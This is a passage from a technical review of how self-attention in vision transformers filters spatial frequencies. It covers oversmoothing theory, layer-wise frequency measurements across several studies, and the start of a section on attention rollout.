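The theorem's "high-frequency component" contains everything except the average. If the left half of a photograph is dark and the right half is bright, a channel that follows brightness completes one cycle across the grid, the slowest variation possible. Under the definition, this is high-frequency content, and so is a checkerboard of alternating patches. Shuffling the patches would change the picture's layout but not the size of either component. The theorem therefore doesn't separate texture from structure, or even fine grid patterns from coarse ones.

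Fine image texture can also end up in the DC component. Before the network adds position embeddings, the 28-cycle stripes from the earlier example produce identical tokens, so all of their signal is DC. Repeated attention would therefore preserve the fact that the picture has fine stripes but erase which side of it is darker. Someone thinking about image frequency would expect a "low-pass" filter to do the opposite.

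The theorem applies equally to all 144 heads of ViT-Base and to the heads of an untrained network with random weights, so it can't support the claim that some heads handle low frequencies and others high ones.

### How fast the variation shrinks

For a single attention step, Wang and colleagues give a bound. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, attention matrix $A$ and value matrix $W_V$, it is

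$$\lVert \mathrm{HC}[AXW_V]\rVert_F\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\;\lVert \mathrm{HC}[X]\rVert_F$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest absolute score before the softmax, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\lVert W_V\rVert_2$ is the most by which the value matrix can stretch a vector.

The bound is true but nearly uninformative when attention is uniform, which is where smoothing is strongest. If all scores are zero, every token gives every other the same weight, $\alpha$ is 0 and the square root equals 1. The bound then allows all the variation to survive, apart from the effect of the value matrix. In fact none survives, because every token receives the same average.

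The square root grows as the scores get larger. For 197 tokens, it is about 2.7 when $\alpha$ is 1 and about 11.5 when $\alpha$ is 3, and it approaches $\sqrt{197}$, or about 14. It never falls below 1, so shrinkage is guaranteed only if the value matrix is small. Wang and colleagues point out that a norm below $1/\sqrt n$, about 0.07 here, is always enough. But a value matrix that small also shrinks the average, and their definition of a low-pass filter depends on the ratio between the two components.

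They then extended the bound to the rest of the layer. Using several heads multiplies the factor by at most a constant. The residual connection adds 1 to it, which always takes it above 1, and the MLP multiplies it again. They concluded that these parts only slow the loss of high frequencies, and that it is "inevitable that high-frequency components are continuously diluted". This doesn't follow, because an upper bound above 1 allows the variation to grow. The ring with a value weight of −0.5 is a counterexample, since each such layer doubles the strength of the finest wave relative to the average. Uniform attention is an even clearer counterexample, because its matrix $\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$ is a low-pass filter that keeps only the average. With a value weight of −1 and a residual connection, the layer computes $z-\mathrm{DC}[z]$, which removes the average and keeps everything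 else.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues also have to be read with the distinction between the attention matrix and the layer in mind. In the clearest demonstration, they removed the residual connections and MLPs from a trained 12-layer DeiT-S. The non-average part of the tokens then decayed exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts for attention alone. Nobody uses such a network, and they note that training a ViT without either part is certain to fail, so their measurements on intact models are more relevant. In DeiT models with 12 and 24 layers, the non-average share of the tokens also fell in the deeper layers, and faster in the 24-layer model.

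### The reply: value weights decide

In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) put the residual connection and the value weights into the analysis from the start. Their simplified layer is

$$X_{\ell}=X_{\ell-1}+A\,X_{\ell-1}W_V W_{\mathrm{proj}}$$

where $W_{\mathrm{proj}}$ stands for the output weights. Let $\lambda_A$ be an eigenvalue of the attention matrix, which belongs to a pattern across tokens, and $\lambda_H$ an eigenvalue of the combined value and output weights, which belongs to a pattern across channels. For each pair of patterns, the layer multiplies the signal by

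$$1+\lambda_H\lambda_A$$

The ring is a special case in which the patterns across tokens are waves and $\lambda_A$ is the head's response. With $\lambda_H=-0.5$ and the smoothing head, the formula again gives 0.5 for a constant pattern and 1 for the fastest alternation.

If the same layer repeats many times, the pair whose factor has the largest absolute value outgrows the others. If that pair includes the constant pattern, for which $\lambda_A=1$, as it always does when all the $\lambda_H$ are positive, all tokens converge to the same vector. If it includes a different pattern, as it does when all the $\lambda_H$ lie between −1 and 0, the tokens stay different, although in the simplest such case they end up as multiples of one vector.

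Dovonon and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the combined weights in trained vision models tend to be negative. This allows a layer to sharpen but doesn't guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the largest factor, not on the sign of most eigenvalues. Suppose nine of ten channel patterns have $\lambda_H=-0.5$ and the tenth has +0.5. With the smoothing head, the constant signal in the tenth grows by half in each layer while nothing in the other nine grows, so the constant eventually dominates.

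The analysis assumes that the attention matrix and the weights are the same in every layer, and it describes behaviour at infinite depth. It also leaves out the MLP and layer normalisation, which rescales each token. Dovonon and colleagues found that negative weights in the normalisation can reverse a layer's filtering. Their proof also treats the eigenvalues of an attention matrix as real numbers, but a matrix with positive entries can have complex eigenvalues, as the copying head's does. The main point still holds for the copying head, which gives a high-pass layer when its value weight is −0.5.

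Both sides prove that attention without a residual connection collapses the tokens to a common vector, and they agree that tokens become more alike with depth in common ImageNet models. They disagree about whether a complete transformer has to behave this way. Dovonon and colleagues have the better argument, since a single counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

Layers can dilute high frequencies relative to the average without erasing them. In a stack of 12 identical layers with the smoothing head and a value weight of +0.5, the average grows 1.5-fold in each layer, or about 130-fold in all, while the fastest alternation keeps its original strength. The ratio of the fastest alternation to the average falls below one percent of its starting value, but a later layer could make the alternation prominent again by subtracting the average.

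### What happens in trained models

Dovonon and colleagues measured oversmoothing by the ratio of the non-average to the average component, the cosine similarity between tokens, and the effective rank, a smooth count of how many independent directions the tokens occupy. In ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L, all trained on ImageNet, the first two measures showed more oversmoothing with depth. The effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models and dropped further in the deeper ones. In contrast, the tokens of a tiny ViT trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, became less alike with depth by all three measures.

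They report how much the attention steps and the MLPs each change the ratio of the non-average to the average component. This breakdown suggests that attention is not sharpening the signal, although the previous result makes it look that way.

| Model | Training images | Change from attention | Change from MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | −0.165 | +0.425 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet | −0.123 | +0.175 |
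| ViT-B | ImageNet | −0.535 | +0.061 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet | −0.961 | +0.258 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | +0.008 | +0.624 |
| DeiT3-L | ImageNet | −1.012 | −0.604 |

Attention lowers the ratio in five of the six models, including the one trained on CIFAR-100, and hardly changes it in ViT-L. In the CIFAR-100 model, the MLPs raise the ratio by more than attention lowers it. That model is therefore good evidence that a transformer can avoid oversmoothing, but weaker evidence that trained attention steps sharpen.

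Two years earlier, *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) had reported the same division of labour, describing attention steps as low-pass filters and convolutions as high-pass filters. Its measurement gives more information about frequency than a split into average and remainder. Park and Kim took the Fourier transform of a ViT's feature maps (its channels laid out on the patch grid) and compared the strength of the highest grid frequency with that of the zero frequency. MLPs raised the relative strength of the highest frequency. Attention almost always lowered it, except in the early part of the network, where attention raised it too.

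The MLP can sharpen a pattern across the grid without comparing neighbouring tokens, because it is non-linear. If a channel rises and falls smoothly once across the grid, mapping its positive values to 1 and its negative values to −1 turns the wave into a sharp step, which adds higher frequencies.

Park and Kim also found that attention reduced the variance of the feature maps, while MLPs in ViTs and convolutions in ResNets increased it. The variance tended to grow over the whole depth of the network. This fits dilution better than erasure, since the tokens did not lose their differences in absolute terms.

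The slogan is broader than these measurements support. An ordinary blur is a convolution, so convolution is not inherently high-pass; the finding concerns the filters that ResNets learn. Park and Kim also linked the grid measurements to a test with noisy photographs, where low-frequency noise harmed the ViT and high-frequency noise harmed the ResNet. They inferred that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture. This inference treats grid frequency as image frequency, and then equates low and high image frequencies with shape and texture.

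The low-pass description has nevertheless remained standard. *Wavy Transformer* (2025), for example, gives it as background and says that attention continuously erases high-frequency information in deeper layers. "Low-pass" reasonably describes what trained attention steps tend to do to variation across the grid, but it doesn't hold for every transformer layer.

Dovonon and colleagues tried to control the effect directly by training models whose combined value and output weights could have only negative eigenvalues, which should sharpen, or only positive ones, which should smooth. This worked on CIFAR-100, where the attention steps raised the ratio by 0.418 in the sharpening model and lowered it by 0.121 in the smoothing model. On ImageNet the changes were small and in the wrong direction, −0.048 for the sharpening model and +0.043 for the smoothing one. The researchers suspect that negative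 normalisation weights caused this reversal. The eigenvalues of the value and output weights alone don't predict how a full-sized model filters.

### Designs that restore high frequencies

Several groups have treated the low-pass effect as a defect and built ViTs that correct it. Wang and colleagues proposed two small changes. The first, AttnScale, splits each attention matrix into uniform attention and a remainder, then enlarges the remainder:

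$$\hat A=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+(1+w)\left(A-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right)$$

Each head in each layer learns its own $w$, which starts at zero, so a 12-layer DeiT-S with six heads per layer gains only 72 parameters. The second change, FeatScale, splits the output of the attention step into its average and the remainder, without changing the attention matrix. The model learns a separate scaling factor for each part in every channel.

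Neither method targets fine patterns specifically. If $w$ is 1 for the smoothing head on the ring, AttnScale doubles the response at 1 cycle from 0.95 to 1.90, but the response at 7 cycles stays at 0 because it was 0 before scaling. In this case AttnScale amplifies coarse layout the most.

*Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (Chen, Gu and Fu, 2025) proposes a stronger intervention with two parts. Attention Inversion gives each head a second filter, which subtracts the smoothed signal from the original, and mixes the two filters in proportions set separately for each token. Frequency Dynamic Scaling takes the Fourier transform of the feature map and multiplies separate frequency bands by learned factors that depend on the input, so it can treat coarse and fine grid patterns differently.

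Chen and colleagues tested their method on ADE20K, where a model has to label every pixel of a scene, and compared it with two methods from Wang and colleagues. They scored the methods by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| Design | ImageNet accuracy of 12-layer DeiT-S (percent) | ADE20K score with DeiT-T |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.8 | 35.7 |
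| AttnScale | 80.7 | 36.8 |
| FeatScale | 80.9 | 37.0 |
| Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation | not tested | 38.3 |

The gains extend to some other models. Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation raised the ADE20K score of a much larger model, DeiT3-L, from 53.5 to 54.1. It also reduced the similarity between tokens in late layers by up to 35 percent.

But Chen and colleagues' theory of their method overreaches. They treat each token's attention weights as a filter and correctly show that its response is 1 at zero frequency and below 1 everywhere else. This doesn't mean that the response falls as frequency rises. The head that attends two places away meets the condition if it also puts a trace of weight on the other tokens, yet it passes the fastest alternation almost intact. They then multiply the responses of successive layers, which is exact only if all tokens use the same pattern of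 weights. Their illustration of vanishing frequencies comes from a stack of 12 pure attention layers. An ordinary layer with a residual connection and a value weight of −1 already subtracts the smoothed signal from the original, as Attention Inversion does, though it can't use a separate mixture for each token.

The Inception Transformer of 2022 instead sends some channels through attention and others through convolution and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. An improvement over a plain ViT then reflects the value of adding these local operations, and is weak evidence about what the plain ViT's heads were doing.

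More recently, *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) uses the theory with the aim of saving computation by processing fewer tokens. Like Wang and colleagues, it treats the tokens minus their average as the high-frequency part. It describes severe collapse as the point at which the attention matrix becomes nearly uniform. A method like this can succeed by discarding redundant tokens even if no head is dedicated to a frequency band.

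If restoring high frequencies improves a model, its ordinary heads may have been discarding something useful. The factors the models learned give some support for this. AttnScale's factors grew in deeper layers, and FeatScale's were consistently larger for the non-average part than for the average, so training favoured more variation between tokens.

The accuracy gains themselves are much weaker evidence. Qian and colleagues' smoothing module improved DeiT-S by exactly as much as AttnScale did. One method smooths and the other amplifies variation, and both add learned parameters, so the accuracy figure can't tell us which frequencies the original heads lacked. Depth doesn't help the explanation either. If oversmoothing were the main problem, deeper models should benefit more, but AttnScale improved the 24-layer DeiT-S by 0.6 points against 0.9 for the 12-layer one, and FeatScale by 0.8 against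 1.1. (The training settings differed somewhat between the two depths.)

Chen and colleagues also applied their method to Spatial Mamba, which mixes information across the image with a state-space mechanism instead of attention. Its ADE20K score rose from 51.8 to 52.3. Since the correction helps a model without self-attention, it may simply be a useful extra component. Retraining a ViT with the correction also changes the heads it was supposed to diagnose.

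## How frequency content changes from layer to layer

Studies that follow an image through a ViT's layers disagree about how its frequency content changes. Some find that frequency falls with depth, which fits the common claim that early layers handle fine detail and late layers handle structure. One finds that it rises, and others find that it rises and then falls. Much of the disagreement comes from the measures, which concern different frequencies. One popular measure is the distance over which heads gather information, which is not a frequency.

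### How far heads look

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced mean attention distance along with the ViT itself. For one head it is

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two patches in pixels. The formula involves no Fourier transform. A head in which every patch attends only to itself scores 0. On a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, a head that spreads its weight evenly scores about 116.

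Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared this distance to the receptive field of a CNN, the region of the picture that a unit can respond to. They found that the distance grows with depth, although some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image while others attended to nearby areas. This local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, where a ResNet processes the image first, so the local heads may serve the same function as early convolutions.

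Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged attention distance over 5,000 images. In ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, they found the same mix of local and global heads in the lowest layers and only global heads in the highest. When the two larger models, ViT-L and ViT-H, were trained on ImageNet alone, their lowest layers did not develop local heads, and the models were much less accurate. Whether early layers attend to small areas therefore depends on the training data.

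Gosthipaty and Paul found that a base-size ViT had more global attention after pretraining on a larger dataset, and less after learning from a CNN's outputs. They compared the general spread of attention distances in a smaller model, whereas Raghu and colleagues checked whether the lowest layers had any local heads, so the seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict.

Gosthipaty and Paul's code also deletes the class token's row and column from the attention matrix without rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. If the patches in a head give 60 percent of their weight to the class token and spread the rest evenly over the image, the head scores about 47 pixels instead of 116. It then looks fairly local, although it draws on the whole image. Simon Kornblith, who co-wrote the 2021 study, helped with this code, so the study's published curves may also lack the rescaling.

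### Why long distance is not low frequency

Long-range attention doesn't always indicate broad structure, nor does broad structure always indicate low frequencies, as the ring of 14 tokens from the discussion of filters shows. The smoothing head is a low-pass filter that removes the fastest alternation completely, yet its mean attention distance is only half a patch, or 8 pixels. A head that copies the token seven places away, on the opposite side of the ring, has a mean distance of 112 pixels but passes every wave at full strength.

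A head's effect on spatial frequencies can also depend on direction. Yeh and colleagues found heads in layers 3 and 4 whose patches attend along a whole row or column. A head that spreads its weight evenly along a row has a mean distance of about 74 pixels. It removes all left-to-right variation but leaves top-to-bottom variation unchanged, even at 7 cycles.

*Attention entropy* measures how widely a head spreads its weight, wherever the patches lie. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) uses it alongside mean attention distance to classify heads as local or global. A head that copies one distant patch has an entropy of zero, while a head that averages the whole image has the highest possible entropy, so the two measures together can distinguish a distant copy from a wide average. But neither measure depends on the value weights, so neither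 shows whether the head moves fine or coarse image content.

A token that attends over long distances still keeps its own patch's content, because the residual connection preserves it. Raghu and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly the centre token responds to each input pixel. About halfway through the network, the responsive region spread across much more of the image, but the token's own patch kept a strong influence. Most of that extra influence disappeared when they measured the attention output before the residual connection. Even in the last block, tokens away from the image border were most similar to the input patch at their own position.

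Raghu and colleagues took subsets of heads from the first block, from the most local to the most global, and compared their output with the features in a ResNet's lower layers. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. The similarity fell steadily as the heads' mean attention distance rose. Local and global heads therefore produce different features, but this measure can't show whether they differ in frequency.

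### Variation across the patch grid

*Relative log amplitude* is Park and Kim's comparison of the highest and lowest grid frequencies, with the Fourier transform taken across the patch grid, written as a difference of logarithms:

$$\Delta_\ell=\log A_\ell(f_{\max})-\log A_\ell(f_{\min})$$

where $A_\ell$ is the amplitude in layer $\ell$ at the highest and lowest grid frequencies. The result is usually negative, and values closer to zero mean more rapid variation from token to token.

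*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare two ways of training a ViT-B on ImageNet without labels. Contrastive learning, here MoCo v3, trains a model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling, here SimMIM, hides some patches and trains the model to reconstruct them. The contrastive model had much weaker high grid frequencies than the masked-image model, and its heads attended over longer distances, especially in the later layers.

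The two measures agree so far, but in the last few layers of the masked-image model, the high frequencies drop while attention stays local. Park and colleagues suspect that these layers act as a decoder, turning the features into a form from which the model can reconstruct pixels. Whatever the cause, short-range attention doesn't always come with high grid frequency in a trained model.

The contrastive model also shows how easily the measure can be misread. In its later layers, the attention maps were nearly the same for every query patch, and the attention step moved all the tokens of an image in almost the same direction. Such a shift can lower $\Delta_\ell$ by enlarging the average, even if the differences between tokens stay the same. The curve then falls because of dilution, as in the stack of smoothing layers, and not because high frequencies were lost.

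The curve also omits the middle of the spectrum, and each point on it reflects everything that has accumulated up to that depth. Raghu and colleagues studied this accumulation in a ViT-B trained on ImageNet by comparing the vector that the residual connection carries past each attention step or MLP with the vector that the step adds. Patch tokens received relatively large additions in the first half of the network. In the second half, the residual connection carried most of their content, while the class token changed more. The spectrum of a late layer's patch tokens therefore depends heavily on earlier layers.

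Park and colleagues equate high frequencies with texture and low ones with shape, and they tested this on the images themselves. Noise at high image frequencies hurt the masked-image model more than the contrastive one, and the contrastive model was better at recognising shapes in pictures with altered textures. The grid measurements and the image tests therefore agree for these two models. This is useful evidence about the training methods, but it doesn't show that grid frequency and image frequency are the same.

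Results from street photographs suggest that a model's frequency spectrum depends on more than whether its training is contrastive or masked. In *Learning Street View Representations with Spatiotemporal Contrast* (2025), a model pretrained on ImageNet had relatively more high-frequency amplitude across its 12 layers than models pretrained on street views. Among the street-view models, the one trained to contrast changes over time leaned towards low frequencies, while the one trained to contrast changes over space leaned towards high frequencies.

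Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frequency-Balanced Retinal Representation Learning with Mutual Information Regularization* that masked autoencoders, a kind of masked image modelling, favour low-frequency content and under-encode fine structures that matter for diagnosis. This finding is compatible with Park and colleagues' results, although the apparent conflict is more direct here. Park and colleagues compared masked training with contrastive training, while Lee and colleagues were concerned with the detail a doctor would need from a retinal image. A model can encode more fine variation than a contrastive ViT and still too little for a diagnosis. The two studies also used very different images.

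### A Fourier transform along the channels

*SpectralKD* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern. The study analyzed CaiT-S24, a 24-layer ViT variant, to choose layers for knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. "Spectral intensity" followed a U-shaped curve, high in the first and last few layers and low in the middle. Individual spectra were nearly flat in the early layers, fell from low to high frequency in the middle layers, and became flat again at the end. Across the four stages of Swin-Small, a hierarchical transformer, the spectra changed from falling with frequency to being flatter and stronger. Tian and colleagues interpret the high frequencies as fine local detail and the low ones as global patterns.

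But they take the Fourier transform along the channels of each token, so "frequency" here means how fast the values change from one channel to the next. The order of a transformer's channels is arbitrary. A token with four channels that hold 1, 1, −1 and −1 has all its energy at one cycle. Swapping the second and third channels gives 1, −1, 1, −1, which has all its energy at the highest frequency. Reordering every weight matrix to match leaves the network's output unchanged for every image, so this frequency doesn't measure a spatial property of the image or the patch grid.

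The U-shape has a simpler possible explanation. Let $\mathcal F_k$ be the transform of a token $x$ with $C$ channels. Parseval's theorem says that the transform preserves total energy up to a constant, and it follows that

$$\frac1C\sum_{k}\lvert \mathcal F_k\rvert\;\le\;\lVert x\rVert_2$$

with equality when the spectrum is flat. The intensity of a layer, which averages the left side over tokens and images, is thus limited by the length of its token vectors. It may rise simply because those vectors grow. Flat spectra are also what one would expect from numbers in an arbitrary order. The falling spectra in the middle layers are harder to account for, but they can't be evidence of smoother image content.

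Distillation from CaiT-S24 did work well. DeiT-Tiny reached 77.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 72.2 percent without distillation and 74.5 percent with a standard method and the same teacher. This doesn't support the interpretation of the channel spectra, because the training loss uses another transform, taken in two dimensions across the patch grid. It compares the teacher's and the student's transforms by their squared differences. By Parseval's theorem again, that is almost the same as comparing the feature maps directly. (It differs slightly because the program keeps only half of the transform.)

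### Recovering the image's own frequencies

Kitessa and Zhao come closest to measuring image frequency layer by layer. They took 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, converted them to greyscale, and divided each image's Fourier spectrum into 12 logarithmically spaced bands. For a 224-pixel image, each band's upper limit is about 1.5 times the previous one's, and the upper six bands lie above 12 cycles per image width. The patch grids of all the models they used are too coarse to represent these frequencies, so information about them has to be in the channels.

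They computed each band's share of the image's total energy, excluding the zero frequency, and fitted a linear probe to predict that share from one vector per image. They trained the probes on 80 percent of the images and scored them by the correlation between predicted and true shares on the other 20 percent. The encoders were DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP, one with 14-pixel patches and one with 32-pixel patches. These are the ImageNet scores, averaged over the 12 bands.

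| Encoder | Average of patch embeddings | Mid-depth | Last layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

COCO gave similar results. Over both datasets the scores started between 0.26 and 0.42, rose to between 0.71 and 0.76 in the middle of the network, and then fell by 17 to 27 percent towards the last layer. The rise and the later fall appeared in all 12 bands. (The introduction speaks of the largest losses at intermediate layers, but the measurements show the highest scores there.)

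Kitessa and Zhao conclude that patch embedding acts like a low-pass filter and that early transformer layers recover frequencies which were inaccessible before. The low starting value doesn't support this, because their method would produce it even if the embedding kept every pixel. The first vector they probe is the average of all the patch embeddings. If $x_p$ holds the pixels of patch $p$, and $W$ and $b$ are the embedding's weights and offset, that average is

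$$\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}(Wx_p+b)=W\bar x+b$$

where $\bar x$ is the average patch. The probe sees only what remains after someone has cut the photograph into squares and blended them into one. Most waves have their crests at different places in different patches, so they cancel. With 14-pixel patches, a wave survives only if its number of cycles along each axis is a multiple of 16, which leaves one wave in 256. With 32-pixel patches, one in 49 survives. The individual tokens may contain the rest, but the averaging removes it before the probe is applied.

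Even if a wave survived, its energy would be hard to measure with a linear probe. Energy is the square of amplitude, so a striped picture and its negative have the same energy, but they contribute opposite values, $+a$ and $-a$, to a linear embedding. A straight line that gives the same output for both values must be flat, so the probe learns nothing about energy from such pairs. A linear probe on the average can work if the network first applies a non-linear function to each token, such as one that maps both $+a$ and $-a$ to $a$. An untrained MLP might raise the scores for this reason alone.

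However, the starting scores are not zero. The lowest band scores best, at 0.4 to 0.6, even though the averaging removes all of its waves. A likely reason is that, before the Fourier transform, Kitessa and Zhao multiply each picture by a Hann window, which fades it out towards the borders. They remove the zero frequency only afterwards. In this order, a uniform grey picture becomes a bright blob in the middle, with energy at one cycle per image width, which is in the lowest band.

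For a photograph with mean brightness 0.45 and standard deviation 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, this leak would account for more than half of the energy counted. The average patch contains the mean brightness, so the probe could use it. The other bands' shares would also depend on brightness, since the shares add up to one. If the code follows the published description, this affects the targets at every depth. Subtracting each picture's mean before applying the window would fix the leak.

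The high scores at mid-depth may also come from scene recognition. Forests contain more fine detail than foggy beaches, so a network that recognises the kind of scene can predict the fine bands' share without measuring any fine detail. Probing an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the architecture, and comparing only pictures of the same kind of scene would show how much comes from scene recognition.

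The fall after mid-depth is better supported, because the comparison uses the same kind of vector at both depths (the class token in CLIP and the average of the patch tokens in DINOv2). The fall was roughly even across the spectrum, which is evidence against the idea that late layers discard fine detail and keep coarse structure.

For CLIP, the last column of the table shows the effect of the learned projection into the space shared with text, not of a further layer. This projection reduces accuracy no more than a random projection to the same size. For DINOv2, the column shows the effect of switching from the averaged patch tokens to the class token at the same depth. This switch lowered the scores in every band, and more at low-to-middle frequencies than at the highest ones. The choice of token alone changes the result by almost 0.09.

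### Tokens from several image scales

RetinaViT, a ViT variant from 2024, allows a more direct comparison of scales. Its input patches come from an image pyramid, which contains the same photograph at five sizes. A patch from a small copy covers a large part of the scene in coarse detail, while a patch from the full-sized copy covers a small area in full detail. Attention to a token therefore shows which scale the model is attending to, at least in the first layer. RetinaViT strongly favoured low-frequency patches in its early layers and shifted towards high-frequency patches in deeper ones.

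This coarse-to-fine order is the reverse of the popular claim. The designers compare it to human vision, which processes coarse structure before fine detail, and suggest that the model first captures the gist of a scene. They did not constrain the attention weights, so the order emerged during training.

The RetinaViT result may not carry over to a standard ViT, where every token comes from the same scale and contains both the coarse and fine content of its patch. A standard ViT also has to combine many tokens to represent large structures. In RetinaViT, a few tokens from the downscaled copies of the image already contain that information, so the early layers can use it immediately.

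Attention to a scale also becomes harder to interpret with depth. After the first layer, a token from a small copy may hold detail gathered from full-sized patches, and vice versa, so a deep layer that attends to "fine" tokens may be collecting coarse content. Even in the first layer, attending to full-sized patches doesn't imply using high frequencies, because those patches also contain an average colour and broad gradients. The experiment shows which token scales the layers attend to most. Finding out which image frequencies they use would require filtering the copies separately and seeing what each layer loses.

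### Visual tokens inside a language model

Many vision-language models pass an image through a ViT and then feed the resulting tokens into a language model. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) measured relative log amplitude in the language model in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. They compared three designs with the same training data and image encoder, SigLIP2. In the "in-context" design, visual tokens join the text and every layer updates them. In the other two designs, each layer instead receives its own projection of the encoder's output.

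With in-context tokens, the relative strength of high grid frequencies rose gradually through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. It was higher for documents and charts than for ordinary photographs at nearly every layer. The other two designs had lower values overall and didn't show this difference between tasks. Their curves can't show how a token changes from layer to layer, because in those designs no layer passes its visual tokens on to the next.

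Suharitdamrong and colleagues ran an intervention, which most studies of layers do not include. They removed the highest grid frequencies from the visual tokens in one quarter of the language model's depth at a time. The in-context design lost the most accuracy. Its losses were mainly on reading text and charts, and mainly when the filter acted in the two middle quarters. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell little. This is good evidence that the middle layers of that design use rapid variation between tokens when the model reads text.

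They also take the greater harm to the in-context design as confirmation that its high-frequency content explains its advantage. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because a filtered in-context token passes its damage on to all later layers, whereas the other designs get fresh, unfiltered tokens as soon as the filtered layers end. It is also unclear how much the filter removes. The cut-off is 90 percent of the highest frequency the grid can represent, which removes about a third of all waves if that maximum is measured to the edge of the square spectrum, but only about 2 percent if it is measured to the corner.

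Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe the high frequencies as texture and edges. For text, it seems at least as likely that the tokens vary rapidly because neighbouring patches contain different letters. The network could represent this variation even after discarding the letters' exact shapes.

### Why depth seems to lower and raise frequency

Most of the conflict disappears when the results stand next to the quantity that each study measured.

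| Measure | What it concerns | Axis of the Fourier transform | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention distance | Distance between patches | None | Rises, with a mixture of near and far heads at the start |
| Relative log amplitude, masked-image ViT | Grid frequency | Across the patch grid | Drops in the last few layers |
| Relative log amplitude, contrastive ViT | Grid frequency | Across the patch grid | Much lower high frequencies than in the masked-image ViT |
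| Spectral intensity, CaiT | Order of the channels | Along each token's channels | High, then low, then high |
| Linear recovery of band energy, CLIP and DINOv2 | Image frequency | Across the input pixels | Rises to mid-depth, then falls in all bands |
| Attention to scaled patches, RetinaViT | Scale of the input patch | None | Coarse patches first, fine patches later |
| Relative log amplitude, in-context visual tokens | Grid frequency | Across the patch grid | Rises, then drops sharply |

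The same operation can push these measures in opposite directions. Suppose the left half of a photograph shows stripes with 28 cycles per image width and the right half is plain grey. After a few layers, one channel holds 1 for striped patches and 0 for grey ones. A head then averages this channel over the whole image and writes the result, 0.5, into a new channel of every token. The head's mean attention distance is long, and the new channel does not vary across the grid. But every token, including the class token, now contains the amount of fine striping in the picture, so a linear probe on the class token can recover a high image frequency better than before.

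Experimenters using the three measures would each be correct about what they had measured, but they would report different results. With the first measure they would report a global layer, with the second low-frequency processing, and with the third better access to high frequencies.

Some of the differences are real, though, because the masked-image ViT, the contrastive ViT and the in-context visual tokens have different curves even on the same grid measure. Training objective, training images and the kind of network all seem to affect how quickly tokens vary at a given depth. So the falling share of non-average content that Dovonon and colleagues found in ImageNet models is common, but depth alone doesn't determine it.

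The evidence for image frequency is much weaker. The fall that Kitessa and Zhao report after mid-depth affects all bands about equally, and the rise they report before it could have several explanations besides a change in frequency content. Neither result is evidence that early layers process the fine bands and late layers the coarse ones.

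## What attention rollout computes and what it leaves out

In the last layer of a ViT, the class token draws on tokens that earlier layers have already mixed, so each patch's token may hold content from all over the picture. A high weight on a patch over a zebra's leg therefore doesn't show that the class token used the pixels there. Attention rollout is meant to trace the weights back to the input patches. It uses only the attention matrices, so it leaves out whatever a layer does by other means.

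### From one layer to twelve

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, begin with a layer that adds the result of attention to its input. If the tokens are the rows of a matrix $X$ and $A$ is the attention matrix, the new tokens are

$$X+AX=(A+I)X$$

where the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every token as it was, stands for the residual connection. The rows of $A+I$ sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them to get shares again. They also average the heads of each layer "for simplicity". For layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads this gives

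$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12\bar A_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \bar A_\ell=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_{\ell,h}$$

and rollout is the product over all $L$ layers, with the first layer on the right:

$$R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

The class token's row of $R$, without the entry for the class token itself, is the heat map.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) uses a small case to show that multiplying the matrices adds up the paths between tokens. Take a two-layer network with a class token and two patches, P and Q. In layer 1, P attends only to Q, and the class token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token attends only to P, so the last layer's attention gives Q no weight. Rollout gives the class token 0.5, P 0.25 and Q 0.25, because half of P's content after layer 1 came from Q. Rollout's answer would be better than the last layer's if attention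 only moved whole tokens around.

### The first tests used sentences

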